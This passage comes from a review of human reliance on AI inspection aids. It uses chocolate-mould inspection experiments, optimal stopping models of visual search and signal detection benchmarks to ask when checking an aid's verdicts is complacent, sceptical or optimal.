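Full verification is a fair standard when operators are told to meet it, as the students in the later experiment were. In that case, operators who skip a reading depart from the task they accepted, but researchers cannot conclude from the instruction that skipping it was a poor use of time.

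The standard also has to be specific to what the operator is checking. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 participants with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missing alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong ones just as often. Averaging their checking of alarms and diagnoses into one score would have hidden this difference.

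### Sampling in the chocolate factory

Müller and colleagues accept Moray's point and cite it in their discussion of overreliance. But the sampling theorem itself doesn't apply to a photograph of chocolate bars, because nothing in the photograph changes while the inspector looks at it. She has to choose how many of the 81 bars to examine before she decides, and the right number depends on how likely a fault is given the AI's verdict, how easy a fault is to find, and how serious it would be to miss one.

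In their experiments, an unusually high 30% of the moulds that the AI called "okay" had a fault, so there was good reason to search them. In a factory with a better AI and fewer faults, the figure might be one in 300. An inspector who gave "okay" moulds the same brief search in both places might be complacent in the laboratory and sceptical in the factory.

In Experiment 2, participants with XAI spent roughly three to three and a half seconds on each "okay" mould and caught about half of the faults. At the laboratory's fault rate, they spent about 22 seconds for every fault they caught. At one fault in 300 moulds, they would spend about 35 minutes per fault, even if they searched just as well when they almost never found anything. Half an hour of an inspector's time may be reasonable for catching a piece of glass, but it would be harder to justify for a hairline fracture in a chocolate bar.

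Müller and colleagues similarly question spending a great deal of effort on the one bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed. They quote Dixon and colleagues, who studied misleading cues in endoscopic surgery and wrote that "quarantining a portion of our attention for unexpected events is wasteful in most circumstances", even though an overlooked finding in that field can harm a patient.

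Extensive checking takes time and can also make the result worse. An inspector who keeps second-guessing a good aid will sometimes overrule a correct verdict, and Müller and colleagues cite evidence that such interventions often worsen the joint result. They also write that participants in psychological experiments generally put accuracy before speed. Participants seem to feel almost a moral obligation to avoid errors, even when the payoffs favour quicker work, and are reluctant to give up cross-checking even when there is almost never anything to find.

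If this tendency carries over to factories, scepticism could be as common a problem there as complacency. Studies that test only for too little checking would miss it. An inspector who checked every bar in every mould would pass all their tests, even though she brought the production line to a standstill.

None of this shows that participants in the chocolate experiments searched enough. Faults were common enough that more searching might have been worthwhile, but the task did not define how serious an omission error was relative to an extra second of search. Without that weighting, researchers can describe a participant's search as short or long but have no basis for calling it complacent or sceptical.

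### When checking is a duty

Efficiency seems the wrong test in some kinds of work. Aerossurance describes a near miss at Bessacarr, England, in May 2015, when a team of railway workers walked back along a line after lunch without having it closed to trains. They had done the same earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be safe again. The team agreed afterwards that complacency had been a factor, and few people would want to judge their decision by whether closing the line was worth the delay.

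A defender of Moray's argument can answer that the calculation would favour closing the line. When a failure could kill people and a precaution takes a few minutes, the precaution is worthwhile even if the danger is remote. If the harm from a failure is a million times the burden of a check that would reliably prevent it, checking is worthwhile as long as the aid fails more than once in a million cases. On this view, a duty to check follows from optimal sampling when the stakes are very high.

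That answer depends on knowing the failure rate, which is hard to estimate from experience when failures are rare. After 1,000 correct verdicts in a row, an AI's true error rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The railway workers were generalizing from one safe walk. A fixed rule keeps people from relying on their own estimates, which are most likely to be too optimistic when nothing has gone wrong yet.

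The person who decides how much to check may also be harmed little by a failure. In Mackowiak and Wiederholt's model, a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would, under assumptions the researchers consider reasonable, want people to prepare more for rare events than they choose to. An inspector paid by the number of items she handles could likewise be sampling optimally for herself but too little for the people who use the product. Anyone who claims that a person's monitoring is optimal therefore has to state whose losses they are counting.

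An inspector who stops checking for faults the AI has missed may be judging her own time correctly and still remove a protection that others rely on. Suppose the AI misses one fault in 100 and the inspector finds nine in ten of the faults it misses. Only one fault in 1,000 then gets through, and the factory may have promised its customers this rate. If the inspector decides that such rare faults do not justify a search, ten times as many will reach customers.

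Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word "complacency" and ask how people perceive and tolerate risk. One inspector may rarely check the AI's output because she underestimates how often it is wrong, while another may know the error rate and consider it acceptable. Their sampling could be identical, but better information would help only the first. The second would need different incentives or a rule. Investigators still use "complacency" freely. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch recorded "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it examined going back to 2005, and Aerossurance wonders whether the category had become convenient.

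Limited attention, which was Moray and Inagaki's starting point, also restricts the duties an operator can meet. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. If so, nobody can meet a duty to stay vigilant for a whole shift, and blaming one operator for a lapse would leave the next with the same impossible duty. People can follow a more specific rule, such as closing the line before walking on it or examining a random sample of the moulds the AI has passed. An employer who wants more checking must provide more time or more inspectors.

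## How long an inspector should keep searching

Moray's argument requires a standard of good sampling, which Müller and colleagues did not set for the chocolate task. The task is simple enough that a standard can be worked out. Each mould has at most one fault, and the inspector has to decide when to stop looking for it. The result can only be an illustration, because the fault rates come from the experiments but the costs are hypothetical.

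### The chance of a fault after each verdict

In both experiments, 85% of the moulds that the AI labelled "faulty" had a fault, compared with 30% of those it labelled "okay". When the highlighted area had no fault, the chance of a fault elsewhere in the mould was 50%, because misplaced highlights and false alarms were equally common.

An empty highlight is a good reason to doubt the AI's verdict that a mould is faulty, but the mould is still more likely to be faulty than one the AI has called "okay". If inspectors should search "okay" moulds, they should search a mould with an empty highlight for longer.

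### What a fruitless search reveals

Studies of industrial inspection often assume random search, in which the inspector doesn't keep track of where she has looked. If there is a fault that she hasn't found yet, she is as likely to find it in the next second as she was in the first. The chance that she has found it by time *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*/τ), where τ (tau) is the average time it takes to find a fault. If τ is two seconds, she finds 39% of faults within one second, 63% within two and 92% within five.

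According to Drury and Watson's *Good Practices in Visual Inspection* (2002), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, τ increases with the area to search and the length of each fixation, and decreases with the size of the visual lobe, the area around the line of sight in which the inspector can detect a fault. People make about three fixations per second, so an average of two seconds means about six fixations, as if each covered a sixth of the mould, or 13 to 14 bars.

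A τ of two seconds is roughly right for Experiment 1. Participants using black-box AI took 2.6 seconds to pass an intact mould that the AI had labelled "okay", and they overlooked 23% of the faults that the AI had missed. If they searched at random, those figures imply a τ of about 1.8 seconds.

Each second without a find makes a fault less likely. Let *p* be the chance of a fault at the start and *q* the chance that one remains after *t* seconds of fruitless search. Then

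*q* = *p* exp(−*t*/τ) / [*p* exp(−*t*/τ) + 1 − *p*].

The first term in the brackets is the chance that there is a fault she has not found, and the rest is the chance that there is no fault. After an "okay" verdict, *q* starts at 30% and falls to 21% after one second, 14% after two and 9% after three.

### When another second stops being worthwhile

Let *c* be the cost of one second of the inspector's time and *V* the cost of a missed fault. If a fault remains with probability *q*, she finds it at a rate of *q*/τ per second, so searching saves *qV*/τ per second and costs *c*. She should stop when the two are equal, at

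*q\** = *cτ*/*V*.

Because *q* only falls as a fruitless search goes on, searching further can't become worthwhile again later. Solving for the time at which *q* reaches *q\** gives

*t\** = τ ln[(*p*/(1−*p*)) · ((1−*q\**)/*q\**)].

Suppose that τ is two seconds, and that the inspector loses one point per second of work and 20 points per missed fault. She should then stop when the chance of a remaining fault falls to 10%. She reaches this point after 2.7 seconds if the AI called the mould "okay", and after 4.4 seconds if she started from an empty highlight. If there is a fault, she finds it 74% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second. Even an inspector who follows the rule perfectly therefore overlooks about a quarter of the faults that the AI missed.

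Drury and Watson's own formula gives shorter times because it counts the full search time even when the inspector finds the fault early. With the same numbers, it gives 2.2 seconds after "okay". That would suit a conveyor belt that shows every mould for a fixed time, but an inspector who sets her own pace saves time whenever she finds a fault, so she can search for longer. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives optimal speeds for both arrangements.

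The best search time can be shorter when faults are harder to find. In Experiment 2, where every fault was a fracture, the same rough estimate puts τ, the average time to find a fault, at about 4.4 seconds. Each second of searching then achieves less, so the best search time after "okay" falls from 2.7 to 1.8 seconds. If τ were six seconds or more, it would be best not to search "okay" moulds at all.

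### When to accept "faulty" without looking

The stopping rule assumes that an inspector who finds nothing passes the mould. That makes sense after a verdict of "okay", but after "faulty" she can also trust the AI and discard the mould. Suppose she loses 20 points for discarding a sound mould, the same as for missing a fault. The table compares the average loss in points from searching for the recommended time with the loss from accepting the verdict at once.

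| What the inspector knows | Chance of a fault | Best search if she passes the mould when she finds nothing | Average cost of searching | Average cost of accepting the verdict at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI called it "okay" | 30% | 2.7 s | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The AI called it "faulty", but the highlight is empty | 50% | 4.4 s | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| The AI called it "faulty", without a highlight | 85% | 7.9 s | 3.2 | 3.0 |

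Under this scoring, blindly accepting an "okay" verdict is clearly a mistake, but blindly accepting a "faulty" verdict from the black-box AI is narrowly the best policy. Accepting "faulty" wrongly discards 15% of these moulds and loses an average of 3.0 points. Searching loses about 3.1 points, 2.8 for the time taken and 0.3 for missed faults. That search can take up to 7.9 seconds, but the experiment allowed only five, and with that limit the loss from searching rises to 3.7 points.

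A brief search can be worse than no search or a longer one. After a black-box AI labels a mould "faulty", the chance that it has a fault stays above 50% for the first 3.5 seconds of fruitless search, so an inspector who passes it after three seconds is more likely to be wrong than right. Participants in Experiment 2 often made this mistake. Their error rates imply that about two thirds of the moulds they passed after the black-box AI said "faulty" had a fault.

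If looking at the highlighted box takes about three quarters of a second, and the box is empty 30% of the time, checking it and then searching when necessary loses about 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.0 for blind acceptance. This supports the original case for XAI, that a highlight can make checking worthwhile where it would otherwise waste time.

In the black-box case, however, the advantage of blind acceptance is easily reversed. If inspectors had no time limit and took an average of 1.8 seconds to find a fault instead of two, searching would be slightly better than blind acceptance.

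### The same habits with one fault in 500

Now suppose a factory uses the same AI, but only one mould in 500 has a fault. The AI still labels 85% of faulty moulds "faulty" and 70% of intact moulds "okay". Among 500,000 moulds, 1,000 have a fault, and the AI misses 150 of them. It also passes 349,300 intact moulds. The chance that a mould labelled "okay" has a fault is therefore 150 in 349,450, or about 0.04%.

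Searching is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a fault exceeds *cτ*/*V*. With τ at two seconds, searching an "okay" mould at all is worthwhile only if missing a fault is worse than losing about 4,700 seconds (78 minutes) of work. In the laboratory, this threshold was under seven seconds. Participants who chose money over course credit earned eight euros an hour, so 4,700 seconds of their work is worth a little over ten euros.

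| What the inspector knows | Chance of a fault in the laboratory | Chance of a fault in the factory | Cost of a missed fault above which searching pays in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI called it "okay" | 30% | 0.04% | 4,700 s of work |
| The AI called it "faulty", but the highlight is empty | 50% | 0.10% | 2,000 s of work |
| The AI called it "faulty", without a highlight | 85% | 0.56% | 350 s of work |

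In the factory, an inspector who discarded every mould the AI called faulty would throw away about 176 sound moulds for each faulty one. This policy was narrowly the best in the laboratory, but it would be very wasteful in the factory.

Suppose that missing a fault is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds of work. The factory inspector should then pass every "okay" mould without looking, check only the box when there is one, and pass the mould if the box is empty. In the laboratory, with the same penalty, she should search an "okay" mould for more than ten seconds. Checking only the highlight is therefore optimal in the factory but overreliance in the laboratory, so a video of her doing it would not show whether she was relying on the AI too much.

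### Random and systematic search

If search is random, the inspector wastes time looking again at bars she has already seen. If she worked along each row without overlap, she could cover the mould once in two seconds, the average time random search takes to find a fault. She would find every fault in that time if she recognised each one she looked at, while random search would find 63%. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats random search as a lower bound on human performance and systematic search as an upper bound.

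Systematic search would reverse the result for black-box verdicts. An inspector would lose about 1.2 points on average by making one complete scan, which would show whether the verdict was right, compared with 3.0 points by accepting "faulty" at once. Whether a real inspector should accept the verdict without looking therefore depends partly on where her search falls between the bounds.

Systematic scanning also changes the best time to stop. Each bar found to be sound leaves fewer places where the fault could be, so the chance of finding it in the next moment rises as the scan goes on. An inspector who had good reason to start a scan therefore has even more reason to continue, and should stop only after one or more complete scans.

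Inspectors seem to stop searching roughly when models of visual search predict they will. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect printed circuit boards under different fault rates and costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, which was optimal according to the researchers' model. *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), an earlier experiment with 60 students, also found that self-paced inspectors' stopping behavior closely matched a model of systematic search.

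Drury and Watson report that inspectors' eye movements look very random on circuit boards and partly systematic on aircraft structures. They add that a model of random search still predicts how often people find a fault in a given time. An inspector can therefore follow a plan while her performance looks random, perhaps because she skips some places and returns to others.

### How closely people follow the optimum

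An inspector should stop after a whole number of scans, and should search for longer when faults are more common or more costly to miss. When the students in Drury and Chi's study looked for a single fault, their stopping time varied with the type of fault but not with the fault rate or the costs.

This may not have been an error. If the best policy is always a whole number of scans, moderate changes in the fault rate can leave the best number unchanged. But an inspector who always scanned the board once, whatever the stakes, would also look optimal in these conditions. To distinguish that inspector from one who adapts, researchers need conditions in which the best number of scans changes from one to two, or to none.

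*Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) gives some reason to suspect that inspectors follow a fixed habit. Ten people had to find potential defects and then decide whether each was serious enough to reject the item. They again stopped after whole scans, and they adjusted their decisions to the probabilities and costs. But they often used simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan or accepting every potential defect they found. The paper concludes that people who do both jobs need training or job aids to perform optimally.

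Drury and Watson are more optimistic, writing that people tend to choose the stopping times that their simple model implies. One of the two studies they cite, *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998), tested how people decide whether to accept or reject a computer chip, not when they stop looking. In its best-fitting model, people weigh probabilities and payoffs but adjust too sluggishly when these change. This would be a problem for an inspector who moved from the laboratory to the factory, where the chance of a fault in an "okay" mould is about 700 times lower.

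In the chocolate data, the optimal search time depends heavily on how much work a missed fault is assumed to lose. In Experiment 2, participants with black-box AI took 3.7 seconds to pass an intact mould after the AI labelled it "okay". If a missed fault loses 20 seconds of work, that is about twice the optimal 1.8 seconds, so they were sceptical in Moray's sense. If it loses about 28 seconds, they stopped at the optimal time.

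The participants' course credit or hourly pay gave them no reason to prefer either figure.

In a real job, the value of a second depends on what else the inspector could do with it. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, note that most earlier research had found people too cautious, deciding too slowly to earn the most reward in a fixed time. But the best level of caution depends on the timing of the task. It is higher when opportunities to decide come slowly, because an inspector then gains less by hurrying. A researcher who ignored the time between moulds could therefore mistake sensible care for scepticism.

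Drury and Watson refuse to weigh the cost of an aircraft crash against an inspector's wages because they consider it unethical. They use the optimal stopping time to understand the pressures on inspectors, such as why someone who expects to find nothing will be tempted to move on.

### Faults that the inspector cannot recognise

The stopping rule also assumes that an inspector who keeps looking will eventually find any fault. It can allow for a fault she misses on one glance but might notice on the next, since this only raises τ. But if she mistakes a fracture for a shadow every time, looking again won't help.

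If the inspector could never recognise a quarter of the faults, her best search time after an "okay" verdict would fall from 2.7 to 1.9 seconds, because searching could remove less of the remaining risk. She would pass more faulty moulds, but searching longer would be a poor remedy. Better training or lighting might help more.

Drury and Watson describe an aircraft inspection study in which researchers separated failures of search from failures of decision. Eleven inspectors examined panels with cracks growing from the rivet holes, and the researchers studied video of their work. When an inspector stopped to tilt a flashlight, move her head or feel a rivet, the researchers inferred that she had noticed something and was deciding about it. The inspectors noticed about 60% of the cracks on average. Drury and Watson attribute most of the missed cracks to search, at which the inspectors were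 all similarly mediocre.

The stopping rule also treats each fault as either found or not found, but a faint mark may leave an inspector 60% sure that it is a fault. *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search* (2014) describes a more complete ideal observer, which accumulates uncertain evidence at every location and across the whole display to decide when to stop. The exact solution was practical to compute only for displays with few locations, whereas a mould has 81 bars, but the paper conjectured an efficient solution for any number of locations.

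### What the inspector believes about the AI and herself

An inspector can follow the stopping rule only if she has some idea of *p* and τ. Participants in the chocolate experiments had to work out the AI's accuracy after a practice round in which it made no errors. At the costs in the example, someone who believed that fewer than one in ten "okay" moulds had a fault would be right, given that belief, not to search them at all. Her mistake would be in her estimate of how often the AI misses faults, and telling her its miss rate might correct it.

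Estimating τ is harder because she has to know how good she is at searching. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes the reasoning behind a verdict of "absent" as "I would have found it". An inspector who overestimates her eyesight will apply this reasoning too soon. Suppose she thinks she needs an average of two seconds to find a fault but actually needs four. After searching a mould with an empty highlight for 4.4 seconds and finding nothing, she believes the chance of a fault has dropped to 10%, when it is still 25%.

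An inspector may base her estimate on the faults she finds, since she seldom learns about those she has missed. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, tested this idea by secretly inserting a target near where a person was looking, at a time the researchers had chosen. This let them control how long people took to find targets without changing the images. The average detection time affected how long people searched when there was no target, but the variability of those times did not.

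Easy faults could make people give up too early on hard ones. In *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects, which they found quickly, and for members of broader categories, which took longer. When both kinds of target were possible, they missed a relatively high proportion of the category targets. The paper suggests that quick finds had shortened their searches.

Highlights might have the same effect. In the XAI block of Experiment 2, participants took 1.2 seconds on average to respond to correct detections, which made up almost half the trials. If these quick finds taught them that faults are easy to spot, they would also have searched unmarked moulds for less time. This could help explain why they passed intact moulds slightly faster, even if they did not trust the AI's "okay". The experiments did not test whether this explanation or reassurance from the AI better accounts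 for the difference.

### Search times when faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, give the example of an airport screener who checks bag after bag and seldom sees a prohibited item. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, say the usual explanation is that people give up after looking at fewer items. *No stone unturned* cites evidence that people also spend less time on each object.

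The stopping rule predicts much of this even for an inspector who makes no mistakes. With τ at two seconds and each missed fault counted as a loss of 20 seconds of work, the optimal search misses 11% of faults when 50% of moulds are faulty, 26% when 30% are, and 44% when 20% are. When only 10% are faulty, she should not search at all, so she misses every fault. A miss rate that rises as faults become rarer is therefore evidence of carelessness only if it rises faster than the optimal rate. *No stone unturned* likewise argues that exhaustively checking for rare targets is not optimal.

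Some misses happen because people press "okay" out of habit and immediately regret it, not because they have judged that further search is a waste of time. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, also found that people responded faster and missed many targets when targets were rare, but missed far fewer when they could correct a response. In the chocolate task, the response ended the trial, so some omission errors may have been slips of this kind.

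People can search for longer when they know a target is present. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes work by Dukewich and Klein in which people gave up sooner on crowded displays when they had to report whether a target was there. When a target was always present and they had to locate or identify it, their error rates stayed stable as the displays became more crowded. An AI's "faulty" verdict gives an inspector weaker assurance that there is a defect to find, and the inspector may lose that assurance if the highlighted area contains no defect.

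### Stopping too soon after an empty highlight

The formula for *q\** does not include *p*, so an inspector who follows the stopping rule searches for longer when a fault is more likely but stops at the same remaining chance of a fault. Whatever the costs, the share of faulty moulds among those she passes should therefore be the same after an "okay" as after an empty highlight.

Participants did not achieve this balance. The trial counts and error rates in the XAI block of Experiment 2 imply that about 18% of the moulds they passed after "okay" had a fault, compared with 37% of those they passed after an empty highlight. In Experiment 1, the figures were about 10% and 23%. If search was roughly random, another second of searching would have uncovered about twice as many faults after an empty highlight as after an "okay". Participants could have caught more faults in the same total time by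 shifting a little of their search time from "okay" moulds to those with an empty highlight.

This is better evidence of overreliance on highlights than a short search time alone, because it holds however serious a missed fault is. But it assumes that participants could have known how likely a fault was. Someone who thought an empty highlight was probably a false alarm would have had a sensible reason to stop early. The pattern in Experiment 2 would fit the rule if participants thought that just under 30% of moulds with an empty highlight had a fault, when half of them did. Participants also spent part of the five seconds looking at the box, although they took only 3.1 seconds on average to respond to a false alarm.

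Such a belief would be hard to correct through experience. An inspector discovers that a highlight was misplaced only if she keeps searching and finds the fault elsewhere. If she finds nothing in the highlighted box, stops searching and passes the mould, the highlight looks to her like another false alarm.

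## Comparing decisions with the best possible use of the aid

Search times can show that an inspector stopped too early, but many studies record only her final decisions. Researchers can still judge these decisions by calculating how many errors she would make if she used the aid in a specified way, such as accepting every verdict or combining the AI's information with her own as well as possible.

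### The score of an inspector who never looks

The simplest benchmark is the error rate that blind acceptance of the AI's advice would produce, which can be calculated directly. In the chocolate task of Müller and colleagues, it would have been 20% of the moulds. Participants in Experiment 2 made errors on 24.3% with black-box AI and 12.5% with XAI.

With black-box AI, the average participant would have done better by relying on the AI alone instead of inspecting the chocolate themselves. The table shows why by estimating the results for a block of 150 moulds from the trial counts and average error rates.

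| Moulds per block, Experiment 2 | Black-box AI | XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong verdicts that participants corrected | 22 | 21 |
| Correct verdicts that participants overruled | 28 | 10 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 36 | 19 |

Participants corrected about as many of the AI's errors with highlights as without them. Nearly all the improvement came from overruling fewer correct verdicts. Of the ten correct verdicts they still overruled, about eight had a misplaced highlight. When participants contradicted the black-box AI about a mould, they were right only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With XAI, they were right 68% of the time.

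The comparison is good evidence that participants relied too little on the black-box verdicts, at least if the aim was to make as few errors as possible. It doesn't rule out that a few participants accepted verdicts blindly, because they would hardly change the average. It also treats discarding a good mould and missing a fault as equally bad, and it ignores the time an inspector saves by accepting verdicts without looking.

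Even with an error rate below 20%, participants might have done better with the same eyesight and the same AI, so that rate does not prove that they used XAI well. To find out how much better they could have done, researchers need a model of the inspector's own judgement.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

An inspector's errors depend on how well she can tell faulty items from intact ones and on how much evidence she wants before she rejects an item. Signal detection theory separates these two factors.

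The theory assumes that each item gives her an impression, weaker or stronger, that it is faulty. Faulty items tend to give stronger impressions than intact ones, but the ranges overlap, because a shadow can look like a fracture and a faint fracture can be hard to see. In the usual version, the impressions from the two kinds of item follow bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means she is guessing, and a *d′* of five means she is almost always right. The criterion is the strength of impression at which she starts to reject items.

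If she rejects a share *D* of the faulty items and a share *C* of the intact ones, then

*d′* = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*C*),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who rejects 84% of faulty items and 16% of intact ones has *z* values of 1 and −1, so her *d′* is 2. If she lowers her criterion, she makes fewer omission errors and more commission errors, but her *d′* stays the same.

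An AI's verdict should change an inspector's criterion, which is how much evidence she needs to reject an item, even though it doesn't improve her eyesight. She should need less evidence after "faulty" than after "okay". Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call this the contingent criterion model and trace it to work by Robinson and Sorkin in 1985.

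The best criterion depends on *p*, the chance of a fault given the verdict. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the inspector should reject an item when what she sees is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as probable for a faulty item as for an intact one. The natural logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p* is the log criterion. It is zero when both states are equally likely, negative when she should lean towards rejecting and positive when she should lean towards passing. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement with the full derivation, divides the log criterion by *d′* to get the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves.

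In the chocolate task, *p* was 85% after "faulty", which gives a ratio of 0.18 and a log criterion of about −1.7. The inspector should then discard the mould even if what she sees is five times as likely with sound chocolate as with faulty chocolate. After "okay", *p* was 30%, which gives a ratio of 2.3 and a log criterion of about +0.8. She should then discard the mould only if what she sees is more than 2.3 times as likely with faulty chocolate as with sound chocolate.

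### Why an ideal inspector also misses more after "okay"

An inspector who moves her criterion in the best possible way will make more omission errors when the AI wrongly reports "okay". The table gives the error rates of an ideal inspector with a *d′* of 2, calculated with the fault rates of the chocolate task.

| What the AI reports | Faulty moulds she passes | Intact moulds she rejects |
|---|---|---|
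| Nothing (no aid) | 9% | 26% |
| "Okay" | 28% | 8% |
| "Faulty" | 3% | 45% |

She misjudges about 11% of all moulds, and no other policy would give her fewer errors. She would misjudge 14.5% if she worked alone and 20% if she accepted every AI verdict. However, she misses 28% of the faults that the AI has missed and only 3% of those it has reported, and she rejects almost half of the intact moulds that the AI wrongly reports as faulty. A researcher who saw only these three figures might conclude that she follows the AI too readily.

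Errors that follow the AI's errors therefore don't prove overreliance, even when a comparison with unaided work shows that the AI caused them. The ideal inspector misses three times as many of these faults with the AI as she would without it. She accepts the extra misses because the same shift in her criterion prevents more errors on other moulds. The comparison groups in the mammography and flight experiments showed that an aid had caused errors, but to show that people relied on it too much, a researcher must also compare their decisions with the optimum.

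Under the theory, the average error rates in the black-box block of Experiment 2 imply a log criterion of about +1.8 after an "okay" verdict and +0.8 after a "faulty" one. Participants shifted their criterion in the right direction, but by 1.0 instead of the optimal 2.6. They also required more evidence than was optimal after both verdicts.

Participants' reluctance to report faults led them to miss faults when the AI wrongly said "okay" and to overrule the AI when it said "faulty". They were even further from the optimum after "faulty" than after "okay", so counting only the faults they missed along with the AI could wrongly suggest that their main problem was trusting "okay" too much. The gap between their criteria after the two verdicts is a better measure of the AI's influence than the errors after either verdict alone, because a general reluctance to reject moulds raises both criteria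 and leaves the gap unchanged.

These estimates are rough because they come from averages across 30 people and because the theory suits judging a doubtful shadow on an X-ray better than searching a mould with 81 bars. An inspector who never looks at the fractured bar has no impression of a fracture to compare with her criterion, so some of the apparent reluctance comes from unfinished search.

### Five ways to combine two opinions

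Bartlett and McCarley studied how far people fall short of the best use of an aid, comparing their performance with the optimum and with several simpler strategies. Participants decided whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The colours were split 52 to 48, which made the task hard, but participants didn't have to search for anything. An automated aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

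The researchers measured each person's sensitivity without the aid and calculated what it would be with the aid under each strategy. The table describes, in terms of inspection, the five strategies that need only a yes-or-no verdict from the aid. The last column shows how far the predicted *d′* was above or below the observed *d′* in the second experiment, where the aid gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

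| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted minus observed *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Follows the aid in half of all disagreements, at random | −0.28 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, matching its reliability | +0.08 |
| Best decides | Always follows whichever of the two is more accurate | +0.25 |
| Either one rejects | Rejects the item if she or the aid reports a fault | +0.45 |
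| Optimal contingent criterion | Moves her criterion by the right amount after each verdict | +0.65 |

Participants' decisions came closest to probability matching. They were right about 85% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have scored 93% by copying it. Even "best decides", which for most of them meant always following the aid, would have been more accurate than what they did.

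Participants shifted their criteria towards the aid's answer by about half the optimal amount. In two other experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have used this to decide when to defer to the aid, but they did no better. Giving them five points for each correct answer and taking away five for each error didn't help either.

Matching one of these benchmarks doesn't mean that people used that strategy. Someone who followed the aid in 93% of disagreements would have shown much larger differences between her criteria than the participants did. The participants reached roughly the sensitivity of probability matching in some other way, which the experiments did not identify.

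*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) applied the same method to a task much closer to inspection. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage, with and without an aid whose text verdicts were right 93% of the time. Efficiency here means how close people's aided performance comes to the optimal model. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip model, the least efficient model the researchers considered. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants could be about the target and how often a target was present, but performance was similar in all three.

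Suppose a screener is right 84% of the time alone, the aid is right 93% of the time, and half of the bags contain a knife. She would be right 89% of the time if she followed the aid in half of their disagreements, 93% if she accepted its advice blindly, and about 95% if she made the best use of both opinions. Compared with blind acceptance, using her own judgment can raise her accuracy by at most about two percentage points, while following the aid in only half of their disagreements lowers it by about four.

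### The harm from overruling a good aid

In several studies of image inspection, adding a human check made the results worse, although most discussions of overreliance assume that it makes them safer. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five preregistered experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same face. People using the system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient models.

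*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* compares two ways of using software that detects explosives. In one, screeners examined each alarm on their screens and decided whether to accept it. In the other, the system's decision was final. Automatic decisions gave better detection but also slightly more false alarms, which the paper describes as still acceptable in operation. Checking the alarms was not complacent, but screeners missed explosives that the system had found because they rejected some correct alarms.

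Comparing people with the aid alone works only if researchers keep the participants who do badly. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested students in a simulated subway checkpoint. When the aid gave plain "danger" and "safe" verdicts, the students' sensitivity exceeded the aid's own by about 70% when the aid was 70% reliable, and by about 11% when it was 90% reliable. This is more encouraging than the other results, but Zhou excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid because Zhou thought he had probably misunderstood or ignored the instructions. The same rule would have removed much of the evidence of people overruling the aid in the other studies. Only six people remained at each level of reliability, so excluding one could noticeably change the results.

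Efficiency scores can also mislead when the aid is poor. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People came closer to the optimum as the aid got worse, but only because ignoring a nearly useless aid is close to optimal. Someone who ignored every aid would look efficient with a bad one and very inefficient with a good one, even though she behaved the same way with both. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 127 participants, who fell furthest short of the optimum with the most reliable aid and the hardest task. It attributes the shortfall to people not relying more on an aid when it is better or when they need it more.

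### People who used an aid almost perfectly

Some people come much closer to the best possible use of the aid. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For three quarters of the images, an AI's answer appeared beside the picture, with darker shades of green for more confident answers. Each participant used one of three AI models, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

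The researchers compared participants with two benchmarks. The first, their test for automation bias, was always choosing the AI's answer. The second counted an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone, which is the score of someone who always knows which to believe. Participants came close to this upper limit with all three models, and even the least accurate AI improved their performance.

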